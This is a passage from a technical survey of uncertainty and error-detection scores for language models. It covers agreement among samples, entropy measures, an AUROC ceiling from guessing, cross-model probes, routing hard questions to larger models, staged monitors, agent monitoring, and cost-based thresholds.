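where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer a. Suppose five of eight answers are wrong, and they are 12, 12, 12, 14 and 20. The index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. It would be 1 if all five were 12, and 0 if all five were different.

The table gives Althoubi's results for Qwen3, averaged over the two model sizes. The last two columns show the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were correct.

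| Problems | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 12% | 3% |
| AIME | 0.12 | 0.23 | 79% | 15% |
| AMC | 0.19 | 0.42 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.63 | 0.76 | 43% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.76 | 20% | 13% |

The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (five sets of problems at two model sizes). On the maths problems, where answers aren't limited to a list of options, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the number the same model gave without it.

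Reasoning corrects many errors, so the two modes were wrong on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Many of these comparisons used a few dozen problems or fewer, and four of the original ten differences could individually be due to chance. The evidence is that the differences are all in the same direction, although they come from only one model family.

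Majority voting matters most on problems that a model mostly gets wrong, because on other problems the majority is nearly always right. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The remaining errors are more similar to each other, but the two effects roughly offset each other in overall accuracy. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, both for the four models that reasoned and for the four that didn't.

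Agreement was a slightly worse error detector with reasoning on. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without for the 8B model, and 0.939 and 0.956 for the 32B model. On the other four sets combined, reasoning lowered it by about 0.06 at both sizes. A model that reasons leaves fewer errors to find, but sampling is a little worse at finding them. (This pattern is clearer in the combined results than within individual sets.)

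Bahuguna couldn't find the mechanism that made agreement do poorly. Althoubi attributes it to wrong answers being similar when models reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement did poorly in Bahuguna's experiments with two models that have no reasoning mode.

### Entropy over answers and entropy over tokens

Althoubi also compared two measures that researchers call entropy. Averaged over the five sets of problems, the entropy of the eight sampled answers had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model, while the entropy of the token probabilities in the written answer had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.62. For Olmo-3 32B, the AUROC of token entropy ranged from 0.39 on MATH-500 to 0.80 on AIME.

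Token entropy's AUROC of 0.39 means that correct answers tended to have higher token entropy than wrong ones. Token entropy uses one sample and entropy over answers uses eight, but this difference can't explain the result, because the noise from having too few samples pulls an AUROC towards 0.5. This is some of the best evidence for the access explanation. After a reasoning trace, token probabilities measure something other than the answer distribution, and their relationship to correctness varies between sets of problems.

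The relationship between the log-probability of the answer tokens and correctness can also reverse. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict correctness on MATH-500. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so a more confident final answer counted as evidence of an error when reasoning was on. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. Each weight measures the effect of log-probability with the other five signals held fixed, so the negative weights don't show that high log-probability would predict errors on its own. Althoubi reports no margins of error for the weights.

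Output length, another signal from one pass, did much better on maths. Longer outputs were more often wrong, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500, whether or not the model reasoned. But it did worse on the other sets for all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.22. Length probably reflects how hard a maths problem is, and it varies much less on multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.80. Counting phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, but this fell to 0.474 after Althoubi controlled for length.

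### The guessing ceiling

Multiple-choice questions make every confidence score look worse, because a model sometimes guesses correctly and no score based on its output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

Althoubi turns this into a ceiling on AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, where a guess is right with probability c. Its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)c, which gives

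s = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Now pick a correct answer at random. With probability s/a the model knew it, and an ideal score ranks it above every wrong answer. Otherwise it was a lucky guess, and the score ranks it above a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

s/a + ½ × (1 − s)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where the chance of guessing correctly (c) is 0.25. The share of questions it knew (s) would then be 0.18, and 53% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. This limits the AUROC to 0.47 + 0.265 = 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is weak, but much of its distance from 1 comes from the test, which counts lucky guesses as correct.

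All 16 of Althoubi's multiple-choice results fell below their ceilings, by at least 0.094. The ceiling helps in interpreting a low AUROC, but it isn't a strict limit. The formula assumes that a model never does worse than guessing on any question, and self-consistent errors violate this. Suppose a model is consistently right on half the questions and consistently wrong on the other half. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.83, but none of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses, so a score that could separate its right answers from its wrong ones would reach 1.

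### Why combining signals helped in one study and not in another

Althoubi combined six signals: agreement, a probe, token entropy, log-probability, length and hedging phrases. On the four sets of problems not used for fitting, the combination's AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. Del and colleagues, however, found that averaging agreement with stated confidence clearly improved on agreement alone.

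The sample count doesn't explain the difference. Althoubi used eight samples, and although Del and colleagues' best-known result uses two, their combined score still beat agreement by 0.057 to 0.090 when they used eight. The tasks probably don't explain it either, since both studies included AIME and GPQA.

The choice of signals is a more likely explanation. None of Althoubi's six signals was a confidence that the model stated after reasoning, which was the signal that worked for Del and colleagues. The other signals may add little to agreement. Del and colleagues also weighted their two signals equally, whereas Althoubi learned the weights on maths problems and applied them to other tasks. Signals such as length and token entropy mean different things in different tasks, so weights that suit one task can be wrong for another.

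The findings may also differ because the studies tested different models. Althoubi's average combines a gain of about 0.014 for the four models that reasoned with a loss of about 0.015 for the four that didn't, and Del and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so the two findings are compatible. A direct test would be to add stated confidence to Althoubi's data with a fixed weight.

### What a second model adds

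A second model can provide information that the first model's answer distribution lacks. Tan and colleagues noticed that models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Their remedy is a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without generating anything. A probe trained on the verifier's hidden states estimates whether the answer is wrong, and the final score combines this with a probe on the original model:

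score = (1 − λ) × original model's probe + λ × verifier's probe.

λ is chosen using labelled answers. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other set. This requires one pass through the verifier, while comparing sampled answers from two models can require 10 to 20 extra generations.

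A larger verifier might help just because it knows more, so Tan and colleagues also varied its size and family. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors, and adding a verifier gave:

| Verifier | Same family as the original model | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.836 (Qwen) | 0.845 (Llama) |
| 70 to 72 billion parameters | 0.869 (Qwen) | 0.879 (Llama) |

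Even verifiers less than half the size of the original model helped, so greater knowledge isn't the only reason verifiers help. Verifiers from a different model family did better at both sizes, but only by about 0.01 and on one question set, and size mattered more. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as verifier, the best λ was 1, so the original model's hidden states added nothing.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than these results might suggest. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of them wrong, and on ten of these they chose the same wrong option, a rate of 71%. The rate expected by chance was 38%, given each model's preference for certain answer letters. The rate was also well above chance when GPT-4.1 was paired with Claude Haiku 4.5, but not clearly so with Claude Opus 4.7. At least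 a third of the answers on which GPT-4.1 agreed with Sonnet or Haiku were wrong. Ding treats this comparison as exploratory because the sample is small and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

Ding's 71% and Tan and colleagues' 9.6% differ less than they seem to. The 9.6% is calculated over all questions on which Qwen was consistently wrong, including those that Llama got right. Ding's figure is calculated over only the questions that both models got wrong, each of which has just three wrong options.

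Bahuguna cites a similar result for newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the questions were reworded, 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and the two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as independent models would. If two models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong, so a second model can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. It can't expose all of them, because both models may make the same mistake.

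### Different answers that are all acceptable

Many questions have more than one right answer. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example "What is a date?" A model may describe a fruit, a day of the calendar or a romantic meeting. Semantic entropy would be high because the meanings differ, although all three answers are right. Another model might give the same nonsensical definition every time and have an entropy of 0.

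Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. They draw ten samples, have a classifier judge each one without seeing reference answers, and use the share it accepts as the confidence score. If the ten answers are split between the fruit, the calendar day and the meeting, the model looks very uncertain by semantic entropy, but this score is 1 because the classifier accepts all ten.

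They tested the idea on OPT, Meta's 2022 family of language models, using ambiguous questions, ordinary questions and a next-word prediction task. Their score detected errors better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison. On 50 ambiguous questions, it did better even when people grouped the answers by meaning for semantic entropy and a language model judged acceptability. Better grouping therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

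Some of the advantage probably comes from the classifier, though. For questions about a passage, Ilia and Aziz used Mistral-Nemo, a newer model than OPT, which could recognise wrong answers by processing the passage itself. Their score also did better on unambiguous questions, where variety among acceptable answers can't explain the advantage. Like the cross-model probe, the score uses a second model's judgement, so it would miss any errors that the two models share.

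### Finding out why samples disagree

An operator may want to ask the user for clarification when the answers vary because the question is ambiguous, but run a search or use a better model when they vary because the model lacks knowledge. The entropy is the same in both cases, but the content of the answers can differ.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* with a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples give Robert Borden as the answer and July as the end of his term, while others give Arthur Meighen and July as the start of his. The samples are consistent on the facts but reflect different interpretations of "in 1920".

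Their method passes ten answers to a second model, which decides whether the disagreement comes from ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. To check these labels, Nan and colleagues rewrote the questions more clearly, sampled again and measured how far the entropy fell:

| Questions and model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
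| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

In all four rows, clarification helped most for the questions labelled ambiguous, so the labels contain some information. But they are far from precise, because entropy also fell considerably for questions where the model was labelled as lacking knowledge, and in the last row the labels made little difference. Nan and colleagues had no independent record of the true cause for any question, so they couldn't measure how often the labels were right.

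For questions labelled as missing knowledge, the second model can also describe the missing fact. Nan and colleagues used these descriptions to search the web and added a passage to the prompt. On physics questions where GPT-4o's answers had varied widely, this raised accuracy from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%. A relevant passage might have helped even if the description was wrong, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the second model had identified the missing fact.

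## Choosing an uncertainty monitor for a deployed system

No score detects every kind of error, so an operator has to pick one that suits the task. The provider has often already narrowed the choice, because many current models return only text.

### What providers let an operator see

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set the temperature and read the token probabilities, hidden states and full reasoning traces, but customers of a hosted model get much less access.

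According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set the temperature or request token probabilities only when reasoning is off. They can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they don't return token probabilities. For models that do, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives a limit of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. First-token confidence normally uses 100, so an operator would have to approximate it, for instance by treating all the missing tokens as one.

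Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 5 that change the temperature. The model reasons by default, but developers can turn this off at all but the two highest effort settings. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 always reason. The reasoning comes back encrypted, and on Opus 5 developers can ask for a readable summary. They pay for the reasoning tokens whether or not they see the text. Merdjanovska and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic doesn't list them among Opus 5's features.

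An operator who wants to measure the distribution of answers users receive can still do so at a fixed temperature, because samples at the default setting come from that distribution. But the operator can't get a greedy answer, which G-NLL needs. Hidden reasoning also rules out the re-asking check by Yu and colleagues, which needs the full trace.

| Access | Examples | Scores an operator can compute |
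|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Stated confidence, agreement, semantic entropy, a second model's judgement |
| Text and token probabilities | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off | All of the above, plus text probability, approximate first-token confidence, label probabilities and weighted digits |
| Weights | Any open-weight model the operator runs | All of the above, plus probes and scores read from the full trace |

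Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, its length can still be available as a signal. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a response used, and Althoubi found that output length detected errors well on maths problems but much less well on other questions.

Hosting also affects the cost of sampling. OpenAI's newer models reject the setting that used to return several answers to one prompt, so ten samples take ten requests. Caching the prompt can lower the cost of repeating it, but this saves little when a model reasons at length. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 5,000 tokens of output costs $0.13, and ten such requests cost $1.30. If the nine repeated prompts were free, the operator would save less than five cents.

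### Sending hard questions to a larger model

A deployed system can also use a monitor to select which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested semantic entropy for this purpose with Google's Gemma-3 1B and Gemma-3 12B. The small model answered each of 250 GSM8K questions ten times, and the questions with the highest entropy went to the large model.

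Entropy picked out the small model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.871, and a separate set of 150 questions gave 0.863. It also led to better answers:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model only, most common of ten answers | 37.2% |
| Large model only | 48.4% |
| Large model for a random 56% of questions | 43.5% |
| Large model for the 56% with the highest entropy | 52.8% |
| Perfect choice between the two models | 57.2% |

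Choosing by entropy beat choosing at random by 9.3 points. It also beat always using the large model, because the small model was right on some questions that the large one got wrong.

Pishehvar and colleagues describe the nine-point gain as coming at matched cost, but they match only the share of questions sent to the large model. Choosing those questions by entropy also requires ten small-model answers to every question. If a small-model answer counts as one unit and a large-model answer as 12, choosing by entropy takes 16.7 units per question. Choosing at random takes 6.7 by their count, or slightly more if we include the small model's answers to the questions it keeps.

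Escalating a wrong answer also doesn't always help, because the larger model may fail too. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.734 for predicting that the small model would fail and the large one would succeed. Both models failed on 43% of the GSM8K questions, so escalation could not have fixed those. On a pilot set from PopQA, both failed on 72%. A search engine would probably help more there than a larger model.

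### Checking whether entropy only measures difficulty

An AUROC of 0.871 could be misleading if entropy only shows which questions are hard. An operator may be able to judge difficulty from the question alone, without generating anything.

Pishehvar and colleagues found this on a set of 96 synthetic arithmetic problems. They estimated difficulty by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a simple program can read from the question. In two runs, semantic entropy computed from ten samples per question had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 for detecting the small model's errors. The difficulty rule, which requires no sampling, did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830.

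On GSM8K, the measure of difficulty was the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. It reached an AUROC of only 0.649, even though it used information that no deployed system would have. Entropy therefore contained information about the particular question beyond how many steps it takes. The entropy scores in the two cases, 0.867 and 0.871, are nearly the same, so an operator can tell the cases apart only by testing a simple rule on the same questions.

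A substitute for sampling that uses less compute failed in a similar way. Pishehvar and colleagues stored the results for past questions and judged each new question by the most similar stored ones. This predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic but 0.518 on GSM8K. Word problems that look alike often differ in difficulty, whereas similar arithmetic problems are about equally hard. Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted the drop before running the GSM8K test, by checking how well the most similar stored questions predicted difficulty.

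The lookup was still somewhat useful on GSM8K, where it detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.607. It uses far less compute per question than sampling. Processing the 150 stored questions took 3,300 units. Compared with always using the large model, the operator would save that much after about 635 questions.

### When the larger model is cheaper

Pishehvar and colleagues also work out when choosing by entropy saves anything. Let γ be the cost of one large-model answer divided by the cost of one small-model answer, and r the share of questions sent on. Every question needs K small-model answers, and a share r also needs a large one:

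cost with sampling = K + rγ

cost of always using the large model = γ

Sampling is cheaper if K + rγ < γ. Moving rγ to the other side gives γ(1 − r) > K, or

γ > K / (1 − r).

The large model must cost at least this many times as much as the small one:

| Samples per question | 10% sent on | 30% sent on | 56% sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
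| 10 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 22.7 |

The larger Gemma model has 12 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and Pishehvar and colleagues use this ratio as a rough value for γ. With ten samples per question and 56% of questions sent on to the larger model, γ would have to be nearly 23 for the system to break even. By that estimate, the system used 39% more compute than using the larger model for everything.

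Five samples detected errors as well as ten, with an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.862 in a fresh run. The cost fell to 11.6 units, just below the large model's 12, with an accuracy of 52.0%. Adding token probabilities to the score allowed the system to send on only 40% of questions, which cost 9.8 units and gave 50.8%. Three samples were too few for entropy alone, whose AUROC dropped to 0.791. (These settings look best on the same 250 questions used to compare them, so they would probably do slightly worse on new ones.)

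The condition is too strict when samples share a long prompt. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt and 20-token answers, ten parallel samples cost 1.8 times as much as one. With 1.8 in place of K, γ needs to be only about 2 when 10% of questions are sent on. An operator should use the measured cost ratio, which will usually be close to K for reasoning models.

### A staged monitor

Not every answer needs the same number of samples. A staged monitor computes a single-pass score for every answer, then draws ten more samples for the 20% with the lowest confidence. The average is

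1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 generations per question,

compared with 11 if every question gets ten extra samples. If the monitor then sends 10% of questions to a larger model, the minimum γ falls from 12.2 to 3.3.

The saving has a price, because confident errors never reach the second stage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the first stage flags 200 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones. These invented numbers divide the 100 errors by what ten samples would show:

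| | Samples would disagree | Samples would all agree |
|---|---|---|
| First stage flags the error | 52 | 8 |
| First stage misses the error | 18 | 22 |

Sampling everything would detect 70 errors, while the staged monitor detects 52. The difference is the 18 errors that the first stage misses but sampling would catch. Another 22 are confident and self-consistent, so neither monitor detects them. The first stage correctly flags the remaining 8, but a second stage that clears every unanimous answer would remove those flags. The second stage therefore shouldn't rely on agreement alone. Averaging agreement with the first score would keep some of the 8 flagged.

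The second stage can't find errors that the first stage missed, but it can remove false alarms. In this example, 140 of the 200 flagged answers are correct. If agreement clears 100 of those, reviewers read 92 answers instead of 200.

How much a real system would lose depends on how often the two scores miss the same errors. Chauhan found that token probabilities and agreement often miss different errors, so the loss could be substantial. An operator can reduce it by flagging 40% of answers, which raises the average to five generations.

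A precaution that uses less compute is to draw ten samples for a random 2% of the unflagged answers. This adds an average of 0.16 generations per question and shows how often the first stage misses something that sampling would catch.

### Giving more samples to questions with disagreement

The first stage can also use sampling. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, draws two answers to each question in a batch. If they match, the question gets no more samples. The method splits the remaining budget equally among the questions whose answers differ.

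For example, a system might have 16 samples to divide among four questions. The first round draws two samples per question. If the samples agree for two of the questions, the other two questions split the remaining eight samples and end up with six each. The total is fixed in advance, unlike in the Bayesian method of Ciosek and colleagues.

Nguyen tested this on five open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and five sets of maths, arithmetic and logic questions. The measure was the accuracy of the majority answer with an average of four samples per question:

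| Model | Four samples for every question | Stop each question when confident | Two samples, then reallocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.5% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.1% |

Reallocation gained 2.3 points on average over an even split. It beat stopping early for the three smaller models but was slightly worse for the two larger ones. The early-stopping rule needed a separately tuned threshold for each model and question set to use the same number of samples as reallocation. With an average of 16 samples per question, reallocation no longer had a significant advantage over an even split, because most questions already had enough samples.

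On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, harder questions got more samples, from 2.5 per question at the easiest level to 5.6 at the hardest. But accuracy improved most at the second-hardest level. At the hardest level, the right answer was often missing from the samples.

These results are mostly about getting better answers, whereas an error monitor is meant to detect wrong ones. In one relevant result, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, disagreement between two answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.742 for the text probability of a single answer. This improvement was modest and required twice as much generation.

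A match between two samples is weak evidence. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, both samples will contain it 49% of the time, and a monitor that draws more samples only when the first two disagree will stop there. Such a monitor shouldn't treat two matching answers as equivalent to ten.

### Monitoring agents

Sampling uses the most resources for agents, which take a series of actions such as searching or running code before they answer. To draw ten samples, the operator has to do the whole run ten times, including the tool calls. If the agent sends emails or changes files, the operator can't safely repeat the run without a copy of the environment.

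*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores based on ten sampled runs with a score read from a single run. The agent could search for information over up to six steps, and every method assigned scores to the same final answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

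Their single-run score comes from a small trained network that goes through the run step by step. At each step it takes a compressed version of the hidden state, the average and maximum surprise of the tokens, the length of the output and whether the action was in a valid format. It keeps a running distribution over four levels of risk, updates it at every step, and converts the final distribution into a probability that the answer is wrong. The network learned from 512 questions with known answers, and the test used 1,024 others. The AUROCs were:

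| Questions and model | Token entropy, one run | Semantic entropy, ten runs | Trained network, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.719 |

The trained network did best each time while generating about a tenth as much text. All the features that Shi and colleagues list for it come from one run, but they also mention auxiliary sampled runs without saying clearly which scores use them. The network was trained on labelled answers, which semantic entropy didn't have, so part of its lead may come from the labels. The training and test questions also came from the same datasets, and probes often do worse on unfamiliar data.

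Token entropy is a fairer comparison because it needs no training. It scored only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than sampling with ten runs. Nine or ten extra runs are a lot of compute for that gain, at least with these small models and short tasks.

The practical gains from the trained network were also smaller than the AUROCs might suggest. If the operator rejected the 30% of Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA answers that the network rated riskiest, 83.4% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 80.6% using semantic entropy. On StrategyQA, the figures were 74.7% and 74.5%.

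Shi and colleagues also tested a related method for passing uncertainty from one agent to another. The first agent sends its candidate answers with probabilities and hidden-state features, and a trained network updates them as new evidence arrives. On yes/no questions from BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, this method used 578 tokens per question and had an AUROC of 0.796. UProp, which samples alternative runs and decisions, used 4,489 tokens and had an AUROC of 0.558. But Shi and colleagues' method can revise the answers as well as score them, so the two AUROCs refer to different final answers. The token counts also leave out the time and memory needed to store and update hidden states.

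### Which monitor to try first

The table gives a starting point for each combination of task and access. Choices marked E rest on a direct comparison in some of the experiments, and those marked I are inferred from related results.

| Task | Text only | Text and token probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | Agreement among ten samples (E) | First-token confidence or text probability (E) | The same (E), plus a probe if labelled answers are available (I) |
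| Classification | One stated confidence (E) | Stated confidence with weighted digits (E) | The same (E) |
| Long text | Sampling, with claims compared one at a time (I) | Text probability multiplied by disagreement (E) | A probe that predicts factual errors (E) |
| Answer after reasoning | Two samples, averaging agreement and stated confidence (E) | The same, because final-token probabilities are unreliable (E) | A trained check on one full trace (E) |
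| Agent | Stated confidence at the end of the run (I) | Average token entropy over the run (E) | A trained network that reads hidden states (E) |

Most of the choices marked E are based on results from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so applying them to the largest hosted models is an inference. The best reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues found a single stated confidence worked better than ten samples for one hosted model and worse for another. An operator using a hosted reasoning model should test a single stated confidence before paying for a second sample.

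None of these monitors reliably catches self-consistent errors. Where such errors would have serious consequences, it makes sense to have a second model check some of the unflagged answers too.

### Setting a threshold on local data

To set the threshold, an operator needs a random sample of real questions, answered by the same model with the same prompt and settings that the product uses, and a reliable judgement of which answers are wrong. The threshold can't be worked out from published AUROCs.

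Those judgements are worth checking by hand. In the PopQA pilot, Pishehvar and colleagues at first searched only the last sentence of each response for the correct answer, which was often in an earlier sentence. Grading the full response raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%. Any threshold based on the original labels would have been meaningless.

The threshold itself should follow from costs. If a review costs c, an undetected error costs L and the chance of an error is p, a review is worthwhile when

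pL > c, or p > c / L.

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, an operator should review every answer with at least a 5% chance of being wrong. This assumes that reviewers catch every error in the answers they review. If they catch only 80%, the threshold rises to 6.25%. If reviewers can handle only a fifth of the answers, the simplest threshold is the score that separates the least confident fifth from the rest.

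A default threshold can produce worse decisions than never escalating. Pishehvar and colleagues applied a standard cut-off of 0.5 to their lookup method on GSM8K. The method made the right decision about escalation for 73% of questions, while never escalating would have been right for 80%.

Small test sets can also mislead. Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.857 for token confidence on synthetic arithmetic in a pilot with 15 questions, but 0.43, worse than chance, with 96 questions. Even on a fixed set of 96 questions, drawing new samples changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.037, so smaller differences between two monitors mean little at that size.

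Estimating a low error rate takes still more data. Suppose an operator chooses a threshold using one set of questions and tests it on another, where 8 of the 400 accepted answers are wrong. The measured error rate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 4%. Testing on a second set matters because a threshold usually performs best on the data used to choose it.

### Checking the threshold over time

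The share of answers that a monitor flags is easy to track because it needs no labels. If the monitor usually flags 20% of answers and the system gives 1,000 answers a week, random variation in the weekly share has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A rise to 25% in one week almost certainly reflects a change in the questions or the model. A stable share doesn't prove that the monitor still works, because the model could start making confident errors more often without affecting the share flagged.

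Finding those errors requires labelling some unflagged answers. In the staged example, the first stage flagged 200 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of these were wrong. Suppose the operator labels 100 of the 800 unflagged answers at random and finds five errors. This suggests that the first stage missed about 40 errors in total, so it detects about 60 of 100 errors. But five errors in 100 is compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 11%, which puts the share of errors detected between about 40% and 78%. Combining several weeks of labels narrows the range if nothing important has changed in the meantime.

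Providers can change a model or its backend without the operator editing any code. OpenAI has deprecated the response field that identified the backend configuration and the seed setting meant to make outputs repeatable. To detect changes, operators can instead run a fixed set of questions every week and compare the answers and uncertainty scores with earlier runs.

A new model version needs a new threshold, and possibly a different score. According to Anthropic, requests that don't specify whether to reason run without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Switching versions could move a product from direct answers to reasoned ones, and Welch and colleagues found that that change can reverse which score works better. Anthropic also changed how many tokens each effort level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the levels again. Stated confidence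 and agreement both depend on how long a model reasons, so an operator should remeasure them when retesting the levels.

Some systems also switch models for individual requests. For example, Anthropic offers an option that automatically passes requests refused by Opus 5 to another model. The other model has a different answer distribution, so the operator should record which model produced each answer and check whether the same threshold works for both models.
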